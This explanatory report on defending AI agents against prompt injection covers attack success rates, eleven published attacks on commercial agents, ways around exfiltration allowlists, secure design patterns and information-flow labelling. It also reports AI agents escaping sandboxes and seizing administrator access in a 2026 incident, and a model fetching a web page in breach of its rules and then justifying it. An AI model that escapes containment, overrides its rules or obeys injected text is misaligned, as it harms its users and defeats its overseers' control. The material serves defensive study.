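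In the coding test, only 0.56 percent of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, yet the attacker broke 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 27. The successes therefore cluster in certain tasks, and a company needs to know whether its own task resembles one of them. Results also vary widely between environments. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 0.45 percent of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 in coding and 29.7 percent in the browser. VentureBeat noted of the earlier system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic, unlike its competitors, breaks down its results by environment.

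Progress has been fast. VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that attackers who targeted the model while it operated a computer screen succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 percent within 200 attempts. The comparable figure for Opus 5, five months later, is one scenario in 14. But the same February card recorded no successful attacks in coding, while attackers later broke 23 of 40 coding scenarios with Opus 4.8. Whether the newer model was weaker or the newer attacks were stronger, the earlier coding result was a poor guide to the later one.

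The Decoder responded to the browser result of zero failures in 129 scenarios with *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which also recalls that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. The result holds only with two safeguards switched on. One inspects incoming text for apparent injections, and the other blocks tool requests that look dangerous. Both rely on learned judgement, so they lower the failure rate but set no fixed limit on it. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 2.3 percent in similar scenarios.

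### The case for treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that agents should be restricted the way an operating system restricts the programs it runs. An operating system limits which files and devices a program can reach, whether or not the program is well-intentioned, and it has to withstand any request the program makes, including hostile ones. For agents, this means keeping the model outside the trusted computing base. The security argument should then hold whichever model a company installs, so a supplier's update could make the agent less useful but could not give it new powers.

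One proposal places a monitor that enforces the rules at the action boundary, meaning every interface through which the agent reads or affects something worth protecting. For an email assistant, that includes the mail server, the calendar, the file search and its own stored memory. A user, administrator or developer sets the policy at this boundary, and outside content cannot expand what it permits. Several programs can share the monitor's work, as long as each action is checked by at least one of them.

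Under this scheme, no security violation occurs if the monitor blocks a forbidden action, whatever led the model to request it. A stranger may have manipulated the model, or the model may have misread a date or acquired a bad goal in training. However, the scheme does not ensure that the model's answers are true. A manipulated assistant could still give the employee a false summary of her inbox without requesting any forbidden action.

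The researchers claim three practical advantages for explicit policies. People can explain a decision by pointing to a rule, and can check the rules against a specification as well as test them on known attacks. They can also tighten a policy without weakening it elsewhere, because removing a permission never allows something that the old policy blocked. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, since it may make one kind of attack rarer and another more common.

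Three kinds of mechanism would put this into practice: a provable separation of instructions from data, sandboxes with minimal permissions, and information-flow control, which tracks labels on data to restrict where the data can go. The researchers do not claim any of these is ready for agents in general.

### Eleven attacks on real products

To support their case, the researchers examined eleven published attacks on commercial agents and similar tools, and asked which established principles each violated. Least privilege and complete mediation have their usual meanings. Tamper resistance means an attacker cannot alter the trusted computing base. Secure information flow means information moves only where the policy permits. The last principle, which they call "human weak link", requires designers to plan for people who misunderstand a warning or set a policy too loosely.

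| Attack | What the attacker gained | Principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Private data such as emails | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
| Devin, exposed port | Access to all the coding agent's files | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin, leaked secrets | Stored passwords and keys | Least privilege, information flow |
| ChatGPT long-term memory | The user's later conversations | Tamper resistance, information flow |
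| Amp | Power to run commands on a developer's machine | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek | Control of a user's account | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Unauthorised actions in a user's command window | Complete mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator | Personal details from a site where the user had logged in | Information flow, human weak link |
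| Cursor | Code secrets and personal credentials | Least privilege, information flow |
| Claude Code | Keys from a developer's machine | Least privilege, information flow |
| AI ClickFix | Power to run commands through the agent | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

These classifications come from the paper's summary table. The paper's case discussions add least privilege for the ChatGPT memory attack, and complete mediation and tamper resistance for Cursor.

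All eleven attacks violated secure information flow, but the researchers use that category so broadly that almost any prompt injection would qualify. It covers secrets leaving the system and, in the case of Devin's exposed port, also the agent accepting instructions from an unknown source. The six violations of least privilege are more specific, because in each the agent had a power that its task did not require.

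Ten of the eleven cases come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who co-wrote *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. They show that real products have weaknesses, but not how often criminals exploit them or which kinds are most common.

The ChatGPT memory attack exploited a feature that carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next. In the Mac app, a malicious document or website could plant instructions in that memory that made the app send the user's later conversations to the attacker's server, hidden in requests for an invisible image. Tamper resistance failed first, because text from a third party could change the memory, which served as a trusted record of the user's preferences. Least privilege failed because the app could contact any server, whether or not the user's request required it. Information flow control failed when private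 text passed from a trusted store to an unknown server.

Fixing any one of these failures would have limited the damage. The company could fix all three in its email assistant by blocking changes to stored memory while the assistant handles outside mail, restricting the servers it can contact, and checking what leaves the system. None of these measures requires the model to recognise the attack.

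The Claude Code case shows that enforcement outside the model can also fail. The product already required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one such command. With Cursor, the attack worked only if the developer using it had turned off the approval step. Because a monitor enforces its rules consistently, an attacker who finds a gap in them can exploit it reliably.

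### If models become robust enough

One objection to controls outside the model is that better models will make them unnecessary. The researchers accept that model-level defences can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that outside controls take engineering time and reduce speed and utility. The figures for Opus 5 strengthen the objection. Anthropic also points out that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenario and try many times. A criminal usually cannot practise on a company's own assistant, and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection.

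The researchers reply that natural language is ambiguous, so a model that decides what its instructions permit may decide wrongly even without an attacker. Anthropic describes such a case from its internal monitoring. A near-final version of Opus 5 used a command-line tool to fetch a web page, although its instructions clearly prohibited this. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned the rule and then justified breaking it. A monitor that blocked the tool from reaching the web would have prevented the fetch regardless of the model's reasoning.

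Second, they reply that a model's behaviour is fragile. It can vary between identical runs, and even a model set to give the same output for the same input can fail when an attacker changes the input. Adding a second model as a guard helps, but the guard has the same kind of weakness.

How much the model's reliability matters depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and how much harm a failure would do. For an assistant that only sorts newsletters, a robust model may be enough protection. If the assistant can send contracts to strangers, the company should add a fixed rule on sending, since the harm from one successful attack could outweigh the rule's drawbacks.

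### If models become capable of escaping

The opposite objection is that models will become capable enough to find and exploit a weakness in any system built to contain them. The paper cites the cryptographer Matthew Green, who asked in September 2026 whether sandboxing is enough to contain rogue agents. An incident two months earlier had made the question urgent.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents in internal training and evaluation with some model-level safeguards disabled. The agents broke out of their isolated environments, compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. They were pursuing the tasks the evaluation had set, and no outside attacker directed them.

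*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains the escape using the same principles as for the eleven attacks. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct connections to the internet, but a shared service that supplied software packages could make outside requests for them, so mediation was incomplete. The service also let separate runs leave information for one another, which violated secure information flow. The agents turned access meant for fetching packages into general internet access, which violated least privilege. The researchers conclude that OpenAI's implementation failed, and that the incident does not show that containment is impossible.

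This reply is fair, but it proves less than it might seem to, because after any escape an investigator can name a principle that somebody failed to apply. Finding the gap beforehand is harder, and a leading AI developer missed it. The researchers acknowledge that this is especially difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. That difficulty is a reason to keep an agent's environment small and to be wary of agents that can install software and run arbitrary commands.

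Containment has also worked. Anthropic reports that an earlier version of Opus 5 tried to get around its sandbox's network restrictions with a strategy similar to one that another of the company's models had exploited. This sandbox did not have the weakness, and the attempt failed.

The model's own inclinations still matter, because an agent that never looks for a way out is less likely to get past the barrier. After the incident, OpenAI built a test in which agents faced extremely hard security problems and could cheat by attacking systems outside their task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest reasoning effort, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI considers alignment, meaning training a model to act as intended, the main way to prevent such behaviour, with monitoring as a further layer. The position paper instead bases security only on enforcement.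 The evidence so far favours the paper's approach, because OpenAI itself cautions that a score of zero in this test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

### From a wish to a formal policy

Even a monitor that works perfectly needs a correct policy, and for an agent, a person or program has to derive much of that policy from ordinary language. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent's purpose changes with every request. If an employee writes, "Send Maria the latest contract and let the others know," the policy has to specify which Maria and which file the employee means, who the others are, and whether "let the others know" permits sending them the contract too.

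Christodorescu and colleagues work through a simpler request, in which a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is finished. The issue is on GitLab, a site where programmers keep code and discuss problems. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but blocks access to everything else on GitLab and in the user's browser session. A person can see this at once, but a program has to derive it from a request that doesn't mention comment boxes or sessions.

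Enforcement is difficult partly because the monitor receives addresses, file names and tool requests, while people state their wishes in words such as "sensitive" and "harmful", whose meaning depends on the situation. The position paper calls this the semantic gap. The monitor could easily enforce a rule about mouse clicks, but such a rule would be nearly meaningless. A rule against sharing sensitive data has a clear purpose but gives the monitor nothing definite to check.

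The researchers say that a correct translation must produce a formal policy that allows exactly the actions the natural-language wish authorises, in every state the system can reach. If the policy allows more, the monitor will let a leak through. If it allows less, the assistant will refuse legitimate work, and employees may respond by approving every request unread or switching the checks off.

No program can verify this match with certainty, because N is ambiguous. The researchers therefore divide the task into three open problems:

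- Grounding means fixing the terms in advance. The company might define "sensitive" as any file in the legal department's folders, and "outside" as any address that does not belong to the company.
- Checkability means restricting how people express wishes and policies until an automatic comparison becomes reliable. An employee might fill in a form with a file and a recipient instead of writing a free sentence.
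- Synthesis means building a translator with a known limit on how far its policy can differ from the wish, and with the ability to revise the policy as the task develops.

Existing translators typically use a language model, and nothing checks the policy it produces. This puts a model back into the trusted computing base, although it is less exposed than a model that judges every action. If the translator reads only the employee's request, before the assistant opens any outside mail, a stranger cannot influence the policy. The policy may still be wrong, and the employee may not notice.

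That protection weakens as soon as the employee asks for something else. Suppose after the GitLab comment she asks the agent to summarise the same issue, which may contain text from strangers. The system could clear the context and derive a new policy from the new request alone, which is secure but discards everything the agent has learned. If the system keeps the context and the translator reads it, the strangers' text can influence the agent's next permissions.

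## How can a system stop untrusted text from choosing its actions?

It is safest to decide what an agent may do before it reads untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that build on this idea. Their guiding rule is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. The rule also covers the agent's output, which must not include links that carry stolen data or text that manipulates the agent later.

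The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can meet this standard, so each of their designs cannot do some tasks. In a commentary also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) suggests judging the designs on the assumption that an attacker who gets any text into a model's context controls everything the model writes next, including its tool requests.

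Suppose an employee tells the assistant, "Send today's schedule to my boss, John Doe." Anyone can send her a calendar invitation, and one of today's invitations contains a hidden instruction to forward the latest contracts to an outside address. In the ordinary agent loop, the model would read that instruction before choosing its next action, and it might well request a second email that sends the contracts to that address.

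### Choosing the actions before reading

In the action-selector pattern, the model only translates the request into an entry on a list of actions that developers wrote in advance, and it never sees the results. For example, the model might choose "send the calendar for a given day to a given colleague" and fill in the day and the name. Ordinary software then copies the events into an email. An instruction hidden in a calendar event can't redirect the model, because the model never reads it, but the software will still copy it into the email. The restriction also means that the assistant can't summarise a message or do anything its developers did not foresee.

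The plan-then-execute pattern lets the model see results only after it has committed to a list of tool requests. To email today's schedule to john.doe@company.com, the model plans to read the calendar and then send one email, whose text it writes after reading the calendar. Because the software runs only the planned steps, the instruction hidden in the calendar can't add a second email or change the address, but it can still change the text in any way the attacker likes.

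The plan protects the choice of recipient only because the employee named him. If she asks the assistant to tell her regular collaborators that she will be on holiday, it has to identify them from her mail and calendar. A stranger who has sent her enough invitations might get onto the list without injecting anything. A loose plan can also let an injection misuse the planned tools. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a file assistant commits to searching for files and moving them, and an injection then directs it to move confidential files to a public network drive.

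An assistant with a fixed plan can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads. For example, the model can't plan how to "do what Maria asks" until it has read Maria's email. The researchers think such tasks are rare for an email and calendar assistant and expect little loss of utility, but they base this on examples and did not measure it. In one of their examples, the user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. This case is borderline because the assistant can fix the steps in advance (read, search, reply), but the sender decides what it searches for.

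### Keeping the text away from the model that acts

In the map-reduce pattern, an agent that has to send this month's invoices to the accounts department gives each file to a separate model with no tools, which answers only whether the file is an invoice. A second stage sends the files marked "yes" to accounts. A malicious file could still be sent, as could any file that looks like an invoice, but it can't change what happens to any other file. An agent built this way can't do tasks that require reading several documents together, such as finding a contradiction between two contracts.

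Map-reduce is a special case of the dual-model pattern, which Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, had proposed two years earlier. A privileged model reads the employee's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads strangers' text and has no tools. Between them is a controller, a piece of ordinary software that stores each untrusted text under a name such as VAR1 and shows the privileged model only the name. The schedule request would run as follows:

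1. The privileged model asks for today's calendar. The controller fetches it and stores it as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a readable schedule made from VAR1. The controller gives the calendar to the quarantined model and stores its answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks to send VAR2 to John Doe. The controller inserts the actual text and sends the email.

The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can write a false schedule but can't send anything. It also can't add the contracts, because the controller gave it only the calendar. Limiting what the model sees no longer protects confidential material when the model needs that material for its task. If the employee wants a reply to a stranger based on her recent mail, the model processes the stranger's text and her mail in the same context, and its output goes to the stranger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues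 warn that such a reply could contain secrets encoded in invisible characters.

The privileged model also can't respond to what a text says. For instance, it can't decide whether an email is urgent unless the quarantined model must choose from fixed answers that the controller can check. The format has to be very strict. For a coding agent, the researchers suggest passing on only a formal description of outside code, with function names of at most 30 characters. Willison wonders whether even that is safe, since an attacker could name a function "run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance", which refers to a command that deletes files.

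He called his own proposal "pretty bad" when he published it. It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if even one programming mistake lets strangers' text reach the privileged model. An attacker can also manipulate a summary to persuade the employee to paste her own data into the attacker's website.

In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives. For the schedule, it might look like this:

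```
events = calendar.read("today")
text = quarantined_model("Format as a schedule", events)
email.send(to="john.doe@company.com", body=text)
```

A program can contain loops and conditions, so unlike a simple list of steps, it can send the holiday message to an unknown number of collaborators. Software can also analyse the program before running it. According to Willison, Google DeepMind's CaMeL system uses this analysis to check that each piece of data goes only to the right places, which depends on labelling the data.

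The sixth pattern, context minimisation, deals with attacks in the user's own request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to get a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the system then deletes the request, so the model writing the answer receives only the query's results. The answer can't take account of anything else the customer said. Willison adds the condition that the results must not contain any of the customer's original text. In a related medical example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a model's summary of a patient's symptoms could still contain an injection after the original text is deleted.

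Context minimisation would not stop the hostile invitation, because the attack arrives with the calendar. It could help if the employee pasted text from an attacker's website into her request. She has little reason to attack the assistant herself, as long as it has only her access rights.

None of the six patterns protects the wording of the email to the boss if it contains free text from the calendar. The attacker could invent a meeting, or write an instruction addressed to the boss's own assistant. A map-reduce version could protect the wording by reducing each event to a start time, an end time and one of a few categories, and letting ordinary software write the email. The boss would then learn that the employee has an external meeting at three, but not with whom. If he needs the titles, the company has to accept that strangers can write part of the email.

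### Three capabilities that should not meet

One rule of thumb is easier to apply than any of these patterns. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The last is easy to overlook, because a web request, an image loaded from an outside server or a link the user clicks can all carry data. A single tool may supply all three. One connector for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public problem reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish changes. Willison observes that companies usually fix such flaws in their own products by blocking the route for sending data out, but they can't protect users who combine tools from different makers.

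The rule has a forerunner in web browsers. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, written for programmers on the project behind Google's Chrome, allows code to have at most two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. It dates from 2019, as Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, points out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) draws on both ideas. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these:

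- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with a fresh context, Meta requires human approval or some other reliable check. The rule is meant to apply until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the words "changes state" because his own rule covers only data theft, and an injected instruction can also delete or alter things. But he soon objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe. An agent without access to private data can still do harm on a stranger's instructions, for example by posting abuse from the company's public account.

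Meta applies the rule to an email bot in three ways. The bot can read mail only from trusted senders (B and C), work without any real private data (A and C), or read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (A and B). The first version would ignore customers, and the second is useless to an employee. The third is less safe than it appears if it relies on trusted recipients. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that letting the assistant email only coworkers stops data from leaving the company, but an attacker could still make it ask a coworker to approve a payment or ignore a security alert.

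One objection is that a useful assistant needs all three capabilities. Meta largely concedes this, since the rule poorly fits some of the most wanted uses, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. Meta does allow an agent to change which capabilities it has during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

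The design patterns offer another answer by controlling how the capabilities connect. The assistant that sends the schedule has all three capabilities, since it reads strangers' invitations, holds private data and sends email. But the employee chose the recipient, and the model that read the invitations saw only the calendar. The rule of thumb is most useful for finding the tasks that need these patterns. If an assistant answers strangers from confidential files, its replies still need to be checked before they are sent, even with the rule and the patterns in place.

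### Limits at the tool boundary

Whichever pattern the company picks, it also makes sense to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can reach only the files, tools and network connections its task needs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend replacing general tools with narrower ones. A standard command for finding files, for instance, can also run other programs on the files it finds, so the agent should get a search tool that can't. Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them safe but notes that someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox also can't prevent leaks through the outputs it allows, such as a chart drawn from a confidential database.

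The safest default at the tool boundary is to refuse. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) builds a gate that examines each field of a tool request separately and rejects any field that its policy does not mention or whose origin is unclear. The gate checks whether the source of each value had the authority to set it. An error log may supply the name of the file to repair, once trusted code has checked the name, but text from the log can't determine which tool is used or mark a change as approved. In the assistant's case, the recipient would have to come from the employee or the company directory, while the body could include strangers' text as plain data. If another agent later reads the body, that text counts as untrusted again.

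When every check succeeds, the gate uses up an expiring, single-use permission for one exact action, so an injected instruction can't use approval for one email to send five. In tests on 400 coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or call getting through, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks, or 58 percent. The gate did not cause all the other failures; some came from unreadable model output or poor work. The guarantee requires a correct policy and accurate records of what influenced each value. Such records are particularly hard to obtain from a language model.

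Short-lived credentials apply a similar limit to the passwords and keys behind the tools. The assistant might receive a key that reads one calendar and expires after five minutes, so a thief who finds it in a log the next day can't use it. Expiry doesn't stop an injected request that the assistant makes immediately, and OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential doesn't determine which actions are authorised. In his collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison recommends giving coding agents keys from test accounts with strict spending limits, which cap the loss if an attack succeeds.

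### What happens when people approve

Human approval is the usual last resort, but Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. The best figures on this come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users approve carelessly. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

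Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers refused six that it had allowed.

Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose because they were working on someone else's project. An employee approving an email in her own name might look more carefully, especially if the assistant asks her three times a day instead of fifty times an hour. Still, the decline over a session supports the prediction, as does the fact that people start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks switched off.

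Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. They may reject plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger, but they do seem to read them. This favours asking the employee to approve one plan before the assistant opens any mail, followed by a check of each message that leaves the company. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider review fairly easy on a desktop and much harder by voice. Even a careful reader can't see data hidden in non-printing characters, so the software should remove such characters before it shows the employee the draft.

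### What products use in 2026

The makers of widely used assistants have mostly concentrated on limiting the assistants' ability to send data out. Willison considers this the easiest of the three capabilities to restrict without making a product much less useful. The incidents he has collected show how such restrictions fail.

| Product and date of report | Rule on sending data out | How researchers got around it |
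|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Images load only from listed domains | One listed domain had expired, so they registered it |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | The agent's browser opens only listed domains | The list included a site where anyone can record incoming requests |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Traffic goes only to listed domains | The list included Anthropic's own service, which accepted stolen files under the attacker's account |
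| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Emails to the user's own inbox need no approval | Images in such an email sent data out when the user opened it |
| Claude chat, July 2026 | The agent opens only addresses from the user, a search or a page it has already opened | A website offered links letter by letter, and the agent spelled out the user's name by following them |

Each rule worked as written, but the researchers found a way to get data out without breaking it. Anthropic closed the last of these routes by no longer letting Claude follow links from pages it had fetched. The remaining rule comes close to the guiding principle of the design patterns, because a hostile page can't make the agent compose a web address that contains private data.

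OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a broader restriction, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits connections to the web and other services and disables some useful features. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the setting turns off live browsing and image retrieval. An injection in an uploaded file can still distort the answer, and OpenAI warns that data might still escape through connected apps. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, praises the setting because its limits don't depend on an AI system's judgement. He also infers from its existence that ChatGPT's normal settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

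Auto mode instead lets the agent keep all its capabilities and has a classifier judge each action. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend it to most Claude apps. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, made 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. But with auto mode off and no permission checks, an average of only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the test shows little about how much protection the classifier adds. The testers had also tuned their attacks to an older Claude model, not to auto mode. In a separate test with attacks written to defeat the classifier, the classifier still missed 7 percent of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

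Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but he wants more independent evidence. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to use a second package to download model files before running the tests. The second package secretly steals data. The request looks like routine preparation, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could recognise it as an attack. A sandbox that held no secrets and could reach only approved servers would limit the theft even if the attack went undetected.

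## How do labels on data protect integrity and confidentiality together?

Information-flow control labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether a stranger could have influenced it. The system carries these labels along as the agent works and checks them before each action. This makes it more selective than a sandbox, which limits where an agent can send data but applies the same limit to a lunch menu and a contract.

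*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that uses labels on data to protect both integrity and confidentiality in AI agents. Ordinary software around the model tracks the labels and enforces the rules, so nothing the model writes can override them.

### Ordering and combining labels

The simplest scheme has two confidentiality labels, public and secret, and two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted. The labels are ordered, with *x* ⊑ *y* meaning that data labelled *y* is at least as restricted as data labelled *x*. So public ⊑ secret, because fewer people may read secret data, and trusted ⊑ untrusted, because the system is allowed to take fewer actions based on untrusted data.

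When the system derives something from two pieces of data, it labels the result with the join of their labels, written *x* ⊔ *y*. The join is the lowest label that is at least as restricted as both. A summary of a public notice and a secret memo is therefore secret, and a reply based on a trusted file and a stranger's email is untrusted. A lattice is a set of labels ordered this way in which any two have both a join and a highest label that is no more restricted than either, though FIDES needs only the join. Dorothy Denning described information flow in these terms in 1976. The secrecy marks that the older ADEPT system put on its outputs were also joins.

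Pairing the two kinds of label gives four combinations. Trusted public data is at the bottom of the order and untrusted secret data is at the top. The salary file (trusted, secret) and a stranger's newsletter (untrusted, public) lie between them, and neither is above the other. Text derived from both is untrusted and secret.

Two levels of secrecy are too few for a company whose lawyers and accountants keep different secrets, so a label can list people instead. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. Only people who may read both documents may read text derived from both:

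{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

For integrity, the label lists everyone who could have written the data, and the lists combine the opposite way. If A, B and C could have written the first document and B, C and D the second, any of the four could have influenced the combined text:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

In both cases the label becomes more restrictive, since fewer people may see the text and more people could have tampered with it.

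### The agent loop with labels

FIDES adds labels to the ordinary agent loop as follows:

1. The employee's request and the company's standing instructions enter the context. By default they are trusted and public, the lowest label.
2. The model writes an answer or a tool request. The software gives this output the join of all the labels in the context, because it can't tell which parts of the context influenced the model.
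3. The software compares the labels of the tool request and its arguments (details such as the recipient) with the policy for that tool. It runs the tool only if they comply.
4. The software labels the result with the join of the request's labels and the labels of any data the tool read. It gives the same label to anything the tool wrote.
5. The result enters the context and may raise the context's label.

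Because of the fourth step, a calendar entry that contains a stranger's text is still untrusted when the assistant reads it the next day. Labels can also apply to single fields. For example, a mail server can authenticate a sender's address, so the address may be trusted while the subject and body are not.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. A trusted-action rule allows a consequential tool request only if its label is trusted. A permitted-flow rule allows a tool to send data only if every recipient is a permitted reader on the data's label.

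Once the assistant reads the invoice with the hidden instruction to forward three contracts, its context becomes untrusted, so the trusted-action rule blocks any request to send email. The permitted-flow rule would also stop this theft, because the stranger is not a permitted reader of the contracts. But it would not stop a hidden instruction to cancel a meeting, because canceling sends no data to anyone. The trusted-action rule alone would let the assistant send a secret file to anyone the employee named, because the rule treats a request from a trusted context as intentional. For each tool, the company can require both rules or accept either one.

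### Hiding text from the model that plans

With these mechanisms alone, the assistant could do very little after opening its first email from outside, even a harmless one. FIDES therefore adopts the dual-model idea and keeps untrusted text in named variables, which only an isolated model without tools can read. It hides a result only if adding it would raise the context's label, so the planning model may see an email's sender and date but only variable names in place of the subject and body. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents. The request to send an email, and its recipient, can then be trusted even though the body is not.

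The planning model can also inspect a variable. This puts the hidden text into the model's context and raises the context's label, which limits what the model can do afterwards.

For some tasks, the planning model needs only one fact about the hidden text. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no. It enforces the format through constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that doesn't fit as the model writes. The format becomes part of the label, and formats are ranked by how much information they can carry, from a yes-or-no answer to a choice from a short list to free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted "yes" where it would reject an untrusted sentence, because a single bit can't carry an instruction.

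However, the label records only the format. Under Costa and colleagues' definition, joining twenty yes-or-no labels still gives a yes-or-no label, even though the answers together carry twenty bits. A company that relies on this exception should therefore also limit the number of questions.

### A meeting request, step by step

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to read her three latest emails and add a meeting to her calendar if one of them asks for it. One email proposes Friday at three with Alice and Charlie. An agent that had labels but no variables would read the emails, its context would become untrusted, and the trusted-action rule would block the calendar entry. FIDES can proceed as follows:

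| Step | Request | Label of the result | What the planning model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read three emails | Untrusted | A variable name |
| 2 | Ask the isolated model whether any email requests a meeting | Untrusted, yes or no only | A variable name |
| 3 | Inspect the answer | Untrusted, yes or no only | "Yes" |
| 4 | Ask the isolated model for the date, time and participants | Untrusted | A variable name |
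| 5 | Create the event from the details in step 4 | Untrusted | Confirmation of the event |

If the answer in step 3 is "no", the assistant stops. If it is "yes", a strict trusted-action rule would still block step 5, because one untrusted bit has influenced the decision to create the event. To allow the event, the company has to adopt a looser rule that tolerates one untrusted bit and let the calendar tool accept untrusted details.

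An attacker who wrote one of the emails can exploit both concessions. He can turn a "no" into a "yes", invent a meeting and put himself on the list of participants. But he can't make the assistant forward contracts or delete other events, because the planning model never reads his text. The company could also require that the participants come from a trusted source, but then the assistant would need the employee's help to take Alice and Charlie from the email.

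### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of everything the company has stored, identical in all public data but possibly different in their secrets. Write this as *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂. Run the agent on *d*₁, and let *g* be the combined effect of the tool calls it makes. Explicit secrecy requires that

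if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂).

If the same tool calls had run on different secrets, the public data would have been the same. No call may copy a secret, or anything computed from one, to a public place. This also covers paraphrases. If the salary file is in the assistant's context when it writes to a recruiter, the reply has the file's label however the model words it.

Explicit secrecy compares the effects of one fixed series of calls, so it does not cover information revealed by the choice of calls. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to book the large meeting room if the confidential board minutes approve a merger. Anyone who can see the room calendar could learn the board's decision, even though the booking contains no text from the minutes. Explicit secrecy also does not cover timing or the size of network messages. A stronger property, non-interference, would cover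 the choice of calls, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially ban tools that can write public data once any tool may have read a secret. Their formal argument treats the model as deterministic, and the guarantee holds only if the labels are correct.

An agent's choice of actions can reveal private information to an attacker. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who shares a page of real and invented records about someone and asks that person's agent to clean it up. The agent refuses to delete some entries, which reveals the real ones. On an agent connected to live Gmail and Notion services, this attack had a leakage rate of 34.7 percent against an earlier defence that asks a model to detect privacy violations.

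### The measured cost

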